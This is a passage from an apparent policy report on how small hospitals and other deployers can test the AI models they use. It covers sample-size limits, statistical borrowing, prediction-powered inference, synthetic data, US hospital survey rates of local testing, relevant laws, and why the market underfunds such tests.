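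Under older rules of thumb, a test needs at least 100 events, which would take 233 patients in this example. Riley and colleagues simulated repeated tests of that size on a model whose predictions were exactly right. At most levels of predicted risk, the observed rates varied by 20 to 25 percentage points from test to test, compared with 5 to 15 points when each test had 949 patients. With only 100 patients, people whose true risk was below 5% could appear to have a risk of 30%. A hospital that relied on such a test might needlessly adjust an accurate model.

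By a similar calculation, the 25-bed hospital would need about 3,400 discharges, or more than five years of patients, to estimate the slope. This assumes a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.70 and a bell-shaped spread of scores. But the hospital can detect a large error in the average predicted risk much sooner. In the earlier example, the model predicted 108 returns and 72 occurred, an observed-to-predicted ratio of 0.67. The 95% interval is about 0.54 to 0.83, so one year of data is enough to show that the model predicts too many returns.

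An organisation can also run the calculation in reverse, entering the number of available cases to find out how precise its test will be. This helps because meeting a calculated minimum doesn't guarantee a useful answer. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of a heart complication in children with Kawasaki disease, set its minimum at 330 patients with 33 events and collected 443 with 43. The AUROC was 0.69, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.77. The researchers had evidently accepted wider intervals than those in the COVID-19 example.

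### Subgroups

A test that is large enough overall can still be too small for the groups within it. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* describes a sample of 511 patients, the minimum for building one model of kidney injury. It would contain about 370 White patients, 40 Black patients, 18 Hispanic patients and 13 Asian patients, and only some of them would have the injury.

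Results from such small groups are unstable. *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* tests a way to narrow a model's accuracy gap between age groups, but each test set had only 9 to 13 people over 50 with diabetes. Detecting one more of these cases therefore raised the share found in that group by 8 to 11 percentage points. Across five random splits of the data, the gap shrank in three, grew in one and stayed the same in one.

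At the 25-bed hospital, the model missed three of the five returning patients who spoke little English, so the true miss rate for that group could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, from the same series as Riley and colleagues' method, calls for researchers to check subgroups such as sex and ethnicity, "especially when sample sizes are large enough". Small hospitals will seldom have large enough samples, and the patients they can't check may be the ones the developer's data also lacked.

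### Three hospitals in Tennessee

*Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (Brown, Malin and Davis, 2026) compares these requirements with the patients real hospitals have. The researchers studied one network in Middle Tennessee, made up of an urban academic centre and two satellite hospitals in mostly rural areas. All three used LACE+, an index that predicts unplanned readmission or death within 30 days of discharge. The researchers collected its predictions and the patients' outcomes from August 2021 to December 2024.

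They wanted to recalibrate the index, which means adjusting its predicted risks with a simple formula to match the rates at each hospital. They took their minimum numbers from Riley's method and note that the same minimums apply to a hospital that only wants to check the model.

| Hospital | AUROC | Cases required | Average cases available per year, 2021–2023 | Cases in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
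| Urban academic centre | 0.63 | 14,244 | 42,303 | 46,135 |
| Larger satellite | 0.68 | 16,461 | 3,187 | 4,673 |
| Smaller satellite | 0.56 | 15,299 | 905 | 1,584 |

The academic centre collected enough cases in about four months. At their 2024 volumes, the larger satellite would need three and a half years and the smaller one nearly ten. This test needs many more cases than the COVID-19 example, probably because LACE+ barely separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones, so most of its predictions are close together.

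Brown and colleagues fitted each adjustment on one year's patients and tested it on the next year's. An adjustment fitted at the academic centre worked less well at the satellites. Combining the data from all three hospitals nominally gave each of them enough cases, but the academic centre had supplied between 88% and 97% of those cases, so the resulting adjustment was almost identical to that centre's own. When each satellite used only its own data, calibration moved closer to the ideal but varied more from year to year.

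The team also tried oversampling, which means copying existing records at random until the total reaches the minimum. Calibration improved at the larger satellite, which needed about five copies of each record, but not in the same way at the smaller one, which needed about 17. Brown and colleagues suspect that the adjustment had fitted peculiarities of the few patients whose records were copied so many times.

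It is hard to explain why oversampling worked at the larger satellite, since copied cases add no new information. In the same researchers' simulation with intensive-care data from other US hospitals, oversampling made almost no difference. The study covers one network and one weak model, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. But it shows that a small hospital can lack enough cases for a calibration test even if it belongs to a large, well-staffed health system.

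### Waiting for more cases

The simplest remedy for too few cases is to collect data for longer, but combining several years of data assumes that the hospital's patients, its care and the model stayed much the same, which is unlikely over ten years. For the heart-surgery model EuroSCORE, a test that averaged a decade of falling death rates would not have described any single year correctly. Riley and colleagues chose the COVID-19 model as their example because it needed a new test after vaccines arrived, even though its first validation had included 8,239 patients.

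Waiting is most reasonable when the outcome is common and practice changes slowly. In two years, the 25-bed hospital would have enough cases for a usable AUROC for readmission. If the smaller Tennessee satellite started collecting cases in 2026, it would not have enough for a calibration test until 2035, and by then it would probably have replaced the model.

### Borrowing from similar organisations

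A hierarchical model is a statistical method that analyses many sites or groups together. It moves each site's result towards the overall average, and moves results from small sites the most.

Suppose thirty credit unions use the same credit model. The model's average AUROC across them is 0.75, and the true values vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.03. One credit union has 20 defaults and measures an AUROC of 0.62, with a standard error of 0.068. On its own, that result is compatible with a true AUROC anywhere from 0.49 to 0.75. The hierarchical model gives the local result a weight of 0.03² / (0.03² + 0.068²), or 0.16, and the average the remaining 0.84. The combined estimate is 0.73, with an interval of about 0.68 to 0.78.

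This is much more precise, but it assumes what statisticians call exchangeability, which means that before seeing the results, nobody has a reason to expect this credit union to differ from the others in a particular direction. If it lends mainly to seasonal farm workers while the others lend to salaried workers, the model may really perform at 0.62 there, and the calculation would hide the problem the test was supposed to find. The amount of variation between sites also matters. For the COVID-19 mortality model that researchers tested in 16 countries, the range expected at a new site implies a standard deviation of about 0.06. With that much variation, the local result would get a weight of 0.44 and the estimate would be 0.69.

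Small samples seldom provide enough evidence to check the assumption. A cancer trial that statisticians often use as an example tested one drug on ten types of sarcoma, with 2 to 29 patients per type. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) found that hierarchical analysis added substantial information about the individual types, even in cautious versions that allow a type to differ from the rest. *Overlapping Indices for Dynamic Information Borrowing in Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2023) used the same trial to compare methods that first group similar types. The data could not settle which types belonged together, as one method put four types in the group that responded well to the drug and another put only two of those four there.

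The same thing happens in education. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) simulated a large school assessment in which the average state had about two Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander pupils. With so few pupils, an estimate for the group in one state mostly reflects pupils elsewhere. The study's method adjusts how much it relies on data from elsewhere, and its 95% intervals contained the true value more often than those of the standard approach, especially for the smallest groups.

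Evaluators can use these methods on AI systems too. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) estimated performance for groups defined by several characteristics, such as older Black women, by also using data from other groups. Its estimates were considerably more accurate than those from testing each group separately. *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling* applies the same idea to calibration curves from several hospitals. But a small deployer can use data from other organisations this way only if they agree to share their data or results.

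### A few human labels and many machine labels

Some organisations have plenty of cases but too little expert time to judge them all. A clinic with a note-writing system may produce thousands of notes a year but have time to check only 100. Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of human judgements with a large set of machine judgements.

Suppose an AI grader reads 1,000 notes and reports a serious omission in 12% of them. A clinician then checks another 100 notes, chosen at random, and finds serious omissions in 16. The grader flags only 11 of the same 100, ten of them correctly. Its rate on these notes is five percentage points too low, so the clinic adds five points to the 12% and gets 17%. The clinician's 100 notes alone would have given 16%, plus or minus about 7 points. The combined estimate has a margin of about 5 points, which the clinician alone would need around 170 notes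 to match. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is right on average even if the grader is biased, because the human labels measure the bias.

The saving depends on how closely the machine's labels follow the human ones. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, found that the number of human labels needed falls by roughly R², the share of the variation in the human labels that the machine labels explain. If R² is 0.5, the evaluator needs half as many. They tested this on three sets of real data:

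| Task | Human labels needed alone | With machine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the shares of two types of pancreatic cell | 785 | 306 |
| Estimating average blood pressure | 187 | 142 |
| Estimating how many skin images show melanoma | 1,334 | 1,296 |

The melanoma classifier ranked images fairly well (AUROC 0.83) but saved only 38 labels. Only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma, and when an outcome is that rare, even a good classifier explains little of the variation (R² was below 0.05). Many errors that worry a small deployer, such as a missing allergy, are also rare.

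The method also needs a reasonable number of human labels. Chen and colleagues found their formulas least reliable with fewer than about 25, and the clinic that checks 40 notes is not far above that. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Free Lunch* that with few labels, the combined estimate can be worse than the human labels alone unless the machine's labels agree with them closely enough. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) studies a related correction and finds that it beats human-only evaluation only under some conditions.

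Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a language model is no more accurate at a task than the AI system it grades, no correction of this kind can cut the number of human labels by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when the best models of the time graded much weaker ones. This could favour small deployers, who often use cheaper or older systems and can rent a stronger model as the grader.

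The clinician must check a random sample of the notes that the grader reads. If the clinician checks only notes that patients complained about, or only notes from one doctor, the correction will be wrong for the other notes.

Prediction-powered inference can't help the 25-bed hospital estimate its readmission model's AUROC. The hospital's computer system already records which of the 600 patients were readmitted, so the hospital has labels for nearly all of them but too few patients.

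### Can synthetic data replace missing patients?

Synthetic data are artificial records produced by a generator, a model that has learned the patterns in real records. van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, make the strongest case for testing on synthetic data. They trained a generator on a real test set, produced extra records for small subgroups and evaluated the prediction model on those records. They then compared the resulting estimates with the model's performance on a much larger set of real data that they had held back. For subgroups defined by two characteristics, such as young women, the estimates had an average error of 11.9 with synthetic data and 20.3 with the real test set alone. The researchers ask whether the field should move away from limited real test data altogether.

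They also acknowledge that the generator adds no new information. It helps because it learns from the whole dataset how, say, age and blood pressure relate to an illness, and applies this to a small subgroup. This is another form of borrowing, and it fails if the subgroup follows a different pattern. Van Breugel and colleagues warn that the method may not work with only a handful of cases.

A second experiment is closer to a small deployer's situation. The team trained a generator on American cancer patients, then adjusted the synthetic patients to match the known characteristics of British patients. The resulting estimates of accuracy in Britain were off by 0.02 on average, compared with 0.26 for estimates from the unadjusted American data. A developer could do something similar for a small hospital that supplied only the age and sex of its patients. But the method assumes that patients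 of a given age and sex are otherwise the same in both places. It would miss the small hospital's incomplete lists of chronic conditions, for example, unless somebody knew about the gaps and built them into the synthetic data.

Brown and colleagues' simulation, which studied recalibration rather than testing, gives less encouraging results. They grouped intensive-care units from a national database by hospital size, trained a model to predict death at the largest hospitals, and recalibrated it for the smaller ones. The table shows how far the model was from perfect calibration (0 is ideal) in the four groups that had too few patients. The synthetic column gives the best result from three generators, each trained on data from every group in the region.

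| Hospital group | Own data | Own data, oversampled | Real data from all groups | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, group 3 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Northeast, group 1 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Northeast, group 2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Northeast, group 3 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Synthetic data improved on a group's own data only in the South, where real data from all groups did better still. At the third northeastern group, a mixture of synthetic and oversampled records did best in the full results. In a repeat of the exercise with randomly chosen individual hospitals, one type of generator, a variational autoencoder, improved on the hospital's own data at three of six satellite hospitals and roughly doubled the error at two others. The northeastern groups had too few patients to test the recalibrated models reliably, so even the ranking of methods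 there is uncertain.

Brown and colleagues conclude that synthetic data may help small hospitals recalibrate a model. They did not use it to validate one, and they say separate work would be needed to establish whether generated records are good enough for that.

The greatest danger is counting synthetic patients as real ones. Suppose the 25-bed hospital trains a generator on its 600 discharges, produces 20,000 artificial patients and measures an AUROC of 0.70 on them. If it enters 20,000 cases into Hanley and McNeil's formula, it gets an interval of 0.69 to 0.71. But all its information about local patients still comes from 72 real returns, and the true AUROC could be 0.64.

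## Which organisations test, and what does the law require of them?

Any deployer with a model's scores and the real outcomes can calculate the model's accuracy, though it may have too few cases for a reliable figure. Most US hospitals that use predictive models report that somebody has calculated accuracy using their data. Almost everything known about how often deployers test comes from one federally funded survey of hospital technology, run by the American Hospital Association (AHA). The AHA sends the survey to hospitals' chief executives and asks that whoever knows most about the hospital's computer systems fill it in.

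The AHA added questions about predictive models to its survey in 2023. That year 2,547 nonfederal acute-care hospitals responded (58%), compared with 2,253 (51%) in 2024 and 2,351 (55%) in 2025. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* that hospitals that did not respond tended to be smaller, more rural and less often part of a larger system. Researchers correct for this by giving more weight to the small and rural hospitals that did respond. The correction fails if small hospitals with time to answer a long questionnaire are also more likely to have time to test their models.

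### Why the published rates run from 61% to 82%

The survey asks what share of a hospital's predictive models anyone has tested on data from "your hospital or health system". Hospitals answer separately for accuracy, bias and, since 2024, monitoring after a model goes live. They can choose all, most, some, few, none or "don't know".

Paige Nong and colleagues at the University of Minnesota analysed the 2023 answers. McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 61% of those hospitals tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias. For 2024, the federal office for health technology, ASTP/ONC, gives 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). Most of the difference between the two years comes from what each analysis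 counts as testing, rather than from an improvement by hospitals.

| Survey year and analysis | Accuracy, any models | Accuracy, all or most models | Bias, any models | Bias, all or most models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Nong and colleagues | – | 61% | – | 44% |
| 2023, ASTP/ONC | 80% | 63% | 73% | 44% |
| 2024, ASTP/ONC | 82% | 71% | 74% | 57% |

The 82% includes hospitals that tested only a few of their models, and the same measure gave 80% in 2023. Nong's 61% differs by two percentage points from the federal figure for hospitals that tested all or most of their models in 2023, probably because of differences in weighting or missing answers. Huang and colleagues independently analysed both years using the "all or most" threshold and got almost the same results as ASTP/ONC. The main change between 2023 and 2024 was that hospitals already testing some models began testing more of them.

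The "don't know" answers lower the federal figures, so they cannot explain why those figures are higher. In 2024, 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know about bias. ASTP/ONC seems to have included these hospitals in the total, since the 82% that reported accuracy testing and the 15% that did not know leave only about 3% that answered "none". Excluding the "don't know" answers would raise the 82% to about 96%.

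A third analysis, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), gives lower rates for 2024, with 66% of hospitals testing all or most models for accuracy and 53% for bias. It counts 1,752 hospitals as model users, compared with 1,587 in the federal brief, because it includes hospitals whose models run outside the electronic health record. The accuracy rates in both analyses work out to roughly 1,100 to 1,150 hospitals. So either few of the added hospitals tested most of their models, or many of them skipped the question.

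### Which hospitals test

An appendix to the federal brief breaks the rates down by type of hospital. It does not state what share of its models a hospital had to test to be counted, but the figures average out to the 71% in the main results, so they must refer to hospitals that tested all or most of their models. The first column of figures below gives the share of all hospitals of each type that used predictive AI in 2024, and the other columns give shares of the hospitals that used it.

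| Type of hospital | Use predictive AI, 2024 | Test accuracy, 2023 | Test accuracy, 2024 | Test bias, 2024 | Monitor, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 63% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Rural | 56% | 57% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 65% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 61% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 65% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
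| Independent | 37% | 44% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 66% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Market-leading record supplier | 90% | 69% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Other record suppliers | 50% | 53% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

In the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong said the next step was to find out whether the divide between well-resourced and under-resourced hospitals was growing. By these figures, it grew between 2023 and 2024. Critical access hospitals went from 4 percentage points behind other hospitals on accuracy testing to 15, and independent hospitals went from 22 points behind hospitals in larger systems to 35. The small fall in testing among independent hospitals could be chance, since only about 170 of them in the 2024 sample used predictive AI, but a 35-point gap is far too large to be chance.

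A hospital's size seems to matter less than whether it is independent. Hospitals with under 100 beds were 9 points behind those with 400 or more, a gap a quarter the size of the one between independent and system hospitals. A small hospital in a large system can use the system's analysts, and its head office may already have tested the model.

Hospitals that built their own models were also more likely to test them. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that Nong and colleagues attribute this to the similar skills that building and testing require. In 2024, 55% of system hospitals that used predictive AI had some self-developed models, compared with 23% of independent hospitals that used it. Independent hospitals mostly buy finished products, so they are the least able to influence how a model works or to check it.

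However, many small hospitals avoid the problem by not using predictive AI. Out of every 100 independent hospitals, 37 used it in 2024. About 15 of those tested all or most of their models for accuracy, and the other 22 did not. Out of every 100 system hospitals, 86 used it, about 65 tested all or most of their models, and 21 did not. Hospitals in the two groups are therefore about equally likely to use predictive AI without testing most of their models. Because there are more than twice as many system hospitals, they make up about two thirds of the hospitals that do this. The lower testing rate among independent hospitals will matter more as more of them adopt AI.

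Hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to report local testing than hospitals that used them for outpatient follow-up or billing. Nong and colleagues suspect that hospitals wrongly see administrative tools as harmless. Billing and scheduling were the fastest-growing uses. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals using models that had a billing tool rose from 36% to 61%, and the share that had a scheduling tool rose from 51% to 67%.

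Administrative models can affect care. A scheduling tool at the University of California, San Francisco predicted which patients would miss an appointment, using characteristics that included ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, and double-booked their slots. If both patients came, each got less time with the clinician. Staff realised that the tool could harm the patients it picked out, so they instead offered likely absentees flexible times, video visits and help with transport or childcare. An AUROC would not have revealed this problem, because the tool could have predicted absences accurately and still given some groups worse care.

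### What hospitals' answers cannot show

A hospital can tick "all models" whether it studied 200,000 encounters or did an afternoon's work in a spreadsheet. The survey does not collect sample sizes, accuracy figures or outcome definitions, or record whether a bad result ever stopped a hospital from using a model. The 25-bed hospital could truthfully report that it had tested its readmission model, though its 72 readmissions give only a rough estimate of the AUROC. It could give the same answer if the developer had run the test, because the question does not cover who ran it.

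The words "your hospital or health system" matter even more for small hospitals, because a critical access hospital can report a model as tested if its parent system tested it at an academic centre 100 miles away. By the definition in the first section, that is not a local evaluation of the small hospital. The true rate of local testing at small hospitals in health systems is therefore probably lower than the reported rate, but nobody has measured by how much. The difference matters because, in Brown and colleagues' study in Tennessee, adjustments fitted at an academic centre worked less well at its two satellites.

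For-profit hospitals reported testing for accuracy and for bias at the same rate, 85% in 2023 and 83% in 2024, whereas nonprofit hospitals tested for bias much less often than for accuracy. The matching rates may mean that a few large chains each gave one answer for all their hospitals. If so, there are far fewer separate testing programmes than hospitals that report testing.

Respondents may also know little about the models. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1% in 2023 to 17% in 2024. Although 97% of model users named at least one person or group accountable for evaluating AI, those named may not have had the time or skill to do it.

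Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gave a much bleaker assessment than the survey. He told an agency panel in late 2024, "I do not believe there's a single health system" in the country capable of validating an AI algorithm used in clinical care, as KFF Health News reported in *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. Taken literally, this is an overstatement, because the University of Michigan measured the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model on its own patients and Mass General Brigham ran a silent trial across nine hospitals. But those are large academic systems with research teams, and each study covered one kind of model over a limited period. Califf's doubt is more convincing if validation means repeatedly checking every model in use and measuring how their use affects patients.

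A more recent survey suggests that even organisations that test AI often lack the equipment to do it well. *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026) describes a survey of executives at 27 health systems, run by the research firm KLAS and a centre at the Pittsburgh hospital group UPMC. The survey found that 92% tested AI before deploying it, but only 44% had a dedicated place to do so, such as a copy of their live record system. Seventeen respondents complained of relying on spreadsheets and manual workarounds, and 11 of a severe shortage of skilled people or other resources. Because the sample was so small, the 44% could plausibly be anything from 28% to 63% among health systems in general.

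### Generative AI has spread faster than evidence of testing

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used some form of AI and 77% used generative AI. The year before, Everson and colleagues had put generative AI use at 32%, but they counted only tools built into the electronic health record. By that narrower measure, use rose to 61% in 2025. The most common application was note-writing software, which 73% of hospitals used.

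After adjusting for other characteristics, Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI, but no less likely to use generative AI. A note-writing tool needs little of the structured data that a readmission model depends on, which makes it easier for a small hospital to adopt but no easier to test.

The AHA (2025) questionnaire asks about local testing of generative tools separately from predictive models, but no results from those questions appear to have been published. Any results will need careful reading, because the questionnaire's example of accuracy for generative AI is "usefulness of generated text". A hospital could answer yes because its doctors liked the drafts, even if no one had counted how often the drafts left out allergies.

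Using 2024 data, Everson and colleagues counted how many of three practices (accuracy testing, bias testing and monitoring) each hospital applied to most or all of its predictive models. About 47% of hospitals using such models did all three and 33% did none. Of those doing none, 28% already had generative AI in their record system. Of those doing all three, 40% already used it and another 40% planned to within a year. After adjusting for other differences, hospitals with thorough testing were more likely to be planning to use generative AI than already using it. Perhaps they were waiting until they could check it, but the survey did not cover their reasons.

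### Outside US hospitals

There appear to be no comparable national testing rates for community clinics, school districts, local governments or small banks. The AHA survey covers only hospitals, and it exists because the federal government has tracked their use of electronic records for years. Survey questions in other sectors tend to cover whether an organisation uses AI or has a policy on it, so a school district can answer yes to both without having compared an AI's essay marks with its teachers' marks.

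For health services in low- and middle-income countries, the evidence comes mostly from individual research projects, such as the test of English COVID-19 models in Vietnam. These projects show that local testing is possible and can find serious failures, but not how many hospitals in those countries test the AI they use. Researchers who publish a test are also likely to work at better-equipped hospitals than most.

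Even in the US, there is little research on AI in rural health care. KFF Health News' *Rural Health Payout* cites a count of only 26 peer-reviewed studies between 2010 and April 2025. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* reviewed such studies and found that 11 of the 14 papers on predictive AI tested their models in some way, but only one tested a model in a different geographical area. A rural hospital that cannot do its own test is therefore unlikely to find a published one from a similar place. Taylor (2026), in *AI use is growing in healthcare*, reports that Brian Whitacre, an economist at Oklahoma State University who has studied the divide between rural and urban hospitals, argues for investment in hospitals that lack the money to evaluate AI and introduce it safely.

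### What the law asks of deployers

Nong and colleagues suggest several reasons why hospitals do not test, including cost, a lack of technical skill and a belief that nobody requires testing. That belief is largely correct. Of the five sets of rules below, only the 2011 guidance for US banks clearly expected organisations to compare a purchased model's predictions with their own results.

| Rules | Local performance test | Small organisations | Position in 2026 |
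|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not required; deployers must monitor the system | No exemption for small deployers | Main deployer duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| Colorado's AI law | Not required | New law exempts most health care providers of any size | Replaced in May 2026 |
| US rule on patient care decision tools | Not required; "reasonable efforts" against discrimination | No exemption, but regulators consider size | Main duties date from May 2025 |
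| US transparency rule for health software | Not required; binds developers | Not applicable | Government has proposed removing the AI provisions |
| US bank model-risk guidance | Expected under the 2011 text | Lighter expectations for small banks | Replaced in April 2026 |

**The EU AI Act** gives deployers their own duties when a system is "high-risk". That category includes AI that scores loan applicants, decides who gets into a school or assesses claims for public benefits, as well as many AI medical devices. Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that controls the input data must make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates on the basis of the developer's instructions,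 so those instructions largely determine what a small council has to measure.

Article 27 requires some deployers, including public bodies and lenders that score people's credit, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using a high-risk system. They must describe which groups the system will affect and how it might harm them. A school authority could complete this assessment without measuring any error rates among its own pupils. The assessment might still be useful, because listing the groups at risk is the first step in deciding which subgroups to test.

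These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and school admissions, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Act offers small companies lower maximum fines and priority access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised test schemes), but it does not exempt small deployers from Articles 26 and 27.

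**Colorado** came closer to requiring deployers to examine performance. Its 2024 law would have required them to run a risk-management programme and complete regular impact assessments for AI used in important decisions, such as those on loans, jobs and health care. An assessment had to include the measures used to evaluate the system's performance. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from these duties if, among other conditions, they did not train the system on their own data and passed on the developer's assessment. The exemption spared small organisations the cost but left them relying on the developer's evidence.

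Those duties never took effect. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026, the US Department of Justice supported the case, and a federal court suspended enforcement. In May the state replaced the law, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). The new version drops the risk-management programme and the impact assessments. It also exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except when they use AI in employment decisions or to decide whether a patient qualifies for financial help. The new law therefore places no general duty on most hospitals and clinics to assess their clinical AI. Other US states passed AI laws affecting health care in 2026, but Manatt Health's account of them mostly covers chatbots, insurers' decisions and telling patients when AI is used.

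**The federal anti-discrimination rule** under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies to health care organisations that receive federal money, which includes nearly every US hospital. Since May 2025, hospitals and clinics have had to make "reasonable efforts" to find out which of their patient care decision tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The rule covers simple scoring charts as well as AI.

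For the 25-bed hospital, this might mean asking the developer for the readmission model's list of inputs and finding that age is one of them. The hospital could then look for published evidence of bias and tell its nurse when not to rely on the score. The rule doesn't require it to calculate error rates by group. According to the government's explanation of the rule, regulators may consider the organisation's size and resources, and would expect more of a large hospital with an IT department than of a small provider. They may also consider whether the organisation has a process for evaluating its tools.

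A stricter rule would give hospitals a reason to test, but small hospitals would still have too few patients in each subgroup to measure bias. The existing rule requires hospitals to look for tools that use a protected characteristic as an input, but a model without such an input can still work badly for a group, for example because that group's records are less complete.

A 2024 **federal transparency rule** requires developers of certified health record software to give customers information about the predictive tools they supply, including the training data and the results of any external validation. Developers must also report a tool's accuracy on local data or state that no such result is available. This information helps hospitals that know what to look for. The rule doesn't cover tools that hospitals buy separately, and by 2025, 85% of hospitals with generative AI had some from third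 parties.

When President Trump revoked an earlier executive order on AI in January 2025, he did not repeal the regulation. The AHA still lists it among the rules that apply to AI in health care, alongside the FDA's requirement that developers test AI medical devices before selling them. But in December 2025 the government proposed removing the regulation's AI provisions. Small hospitals would lose the most from this change because they are the least able to produce the same information themselves. The closest thing to a standard for hospitals is a voluntary certification that covers validation and monitoring. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched it in June 2026, according to HIT Consultant (2026).

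**Bank regulators** have asked for more than any of these. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk. They told banks to compare models' predictions with actual outcomes, and to check purchased models against their own results too. A bank with 1,000 defaults a year can feasibly do this locally. Guidance is not law, but examiners used it when they inspected banks.

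The regulators always expected less of small banks. When the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many of them, adopted the guidance in 2017, it applied the guidance mainly to banks with more than $1 billion in assets. In October 2025 the Comptroller's office told community banks that they did not have to validate their models every year. In April 2026 the three regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a version that is intended mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover generative AI. A small bank must still obey the laws on safe and fair lending, but it has little official direction on how to test a credit model it has bought. The credit union with 20 defaults a year has a different regulator, which did not take part in either version.

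## Why does the market leave small organisations without test results?

The law rarely requires a local evaluation, so most small deployers will pay for one only if they expect it to be worth more than it costs. It often isn't worth the cost to a single small organisation, even when all the organisations using the same system would together gain far more than the price of the test.

### When a test is worth buying

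Suppose 20 small hospitals are each considering buying the same readmission model (all numbers are illustrative). Each hospital believes the model is equally likely to save it $20,000 over the contract or to cost it $20,000, mostly in wasted nursing time. If it buys the model untested, its expected gain is zero. If a test first shows whether the model works there, the hospital buys only a working model, and its expected gain is half of $20,000. The test is therefore worth $10,000 (V) to each hospital. If the test costs $50,000 (F), no hospital will pay for it alone.

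However, anyone can copy a test result at almost no cost. The other hospitals lose part of its value because their patients and records differ, so let r be the share that carries over to each site. A joint test for n hospitals is worth n × r × V in total, and it pays if that exceeds F plus the cost of organising it. With 20 hospitals and an r of 0.5, the joint test is worth $100,000, twice its price. Suppose it costs another $20,000 to agree on an outcome definition, sign the data contracts and collect the money:

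| Share that carries over (r) | Value to all 20 hospitals | Cost of testing and organising | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $200,000 | $70,000 | $130,000 |
| 0.5 | $100,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| 0.35 | $70,000 | $70,000 | $0 |
| 0.25 | $50,000 | $70,000 | −$20,000 |
| 0.1 | $20,000 | $70,000 | −$50,000 |

If r is below 0.25, the joint test would lose money even if organising it cost nothing. Each hospital would then need its own test, which none of them can justify buying. Recruiting more hospitals helps only if they are similar. If the group grows from 20 hospitals to 40 but r falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the total value drops from $100,000 to $80,000. r also depends on what the hospitals want to know. Because ranking usually carries over better than calibration, a joint test might show that the model is worth considering without showing how many calls a particular nurse would have to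 make.

Even a joint test that is worth more than its price may never happen. At an r of 0.5, each hospital's share of the bill is $3,500 and the result is worth $5,000 to it. But a hospital that doesn't contribute and reads the result later gets the $5,000 benefit for free. If seven of the 20 do this, the other 13 would owe about $5,400 each, which is more than the result is worth to them, so the test doesn't get funded. Economists call this free-riding, and they call the result a public good because many people can use it at once, whether or not they paid. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the argument to AI and concludes that markets supply too few evaluation tools because much of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for them.

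A large hospital might value the same test at $200,000 and run it alone. The result could help the 20 small hospitals, but preparing it for outsiders takes staff time and brings the large hospital little benefit. Academic centres such as Michigan publish partly because research is a core part of their work.

V also leaves out the test's value to the people the deployer uses the system on. If a readmission model misses a patient, the hospital loses some money, but the patient gets ill again. Suppose a test at one hospital would spare its patients $45,000 worth of harm. The test would then be worth $55,000 to the hospital and its patients together, which is more than it costs, but the hospital still would not buy it.

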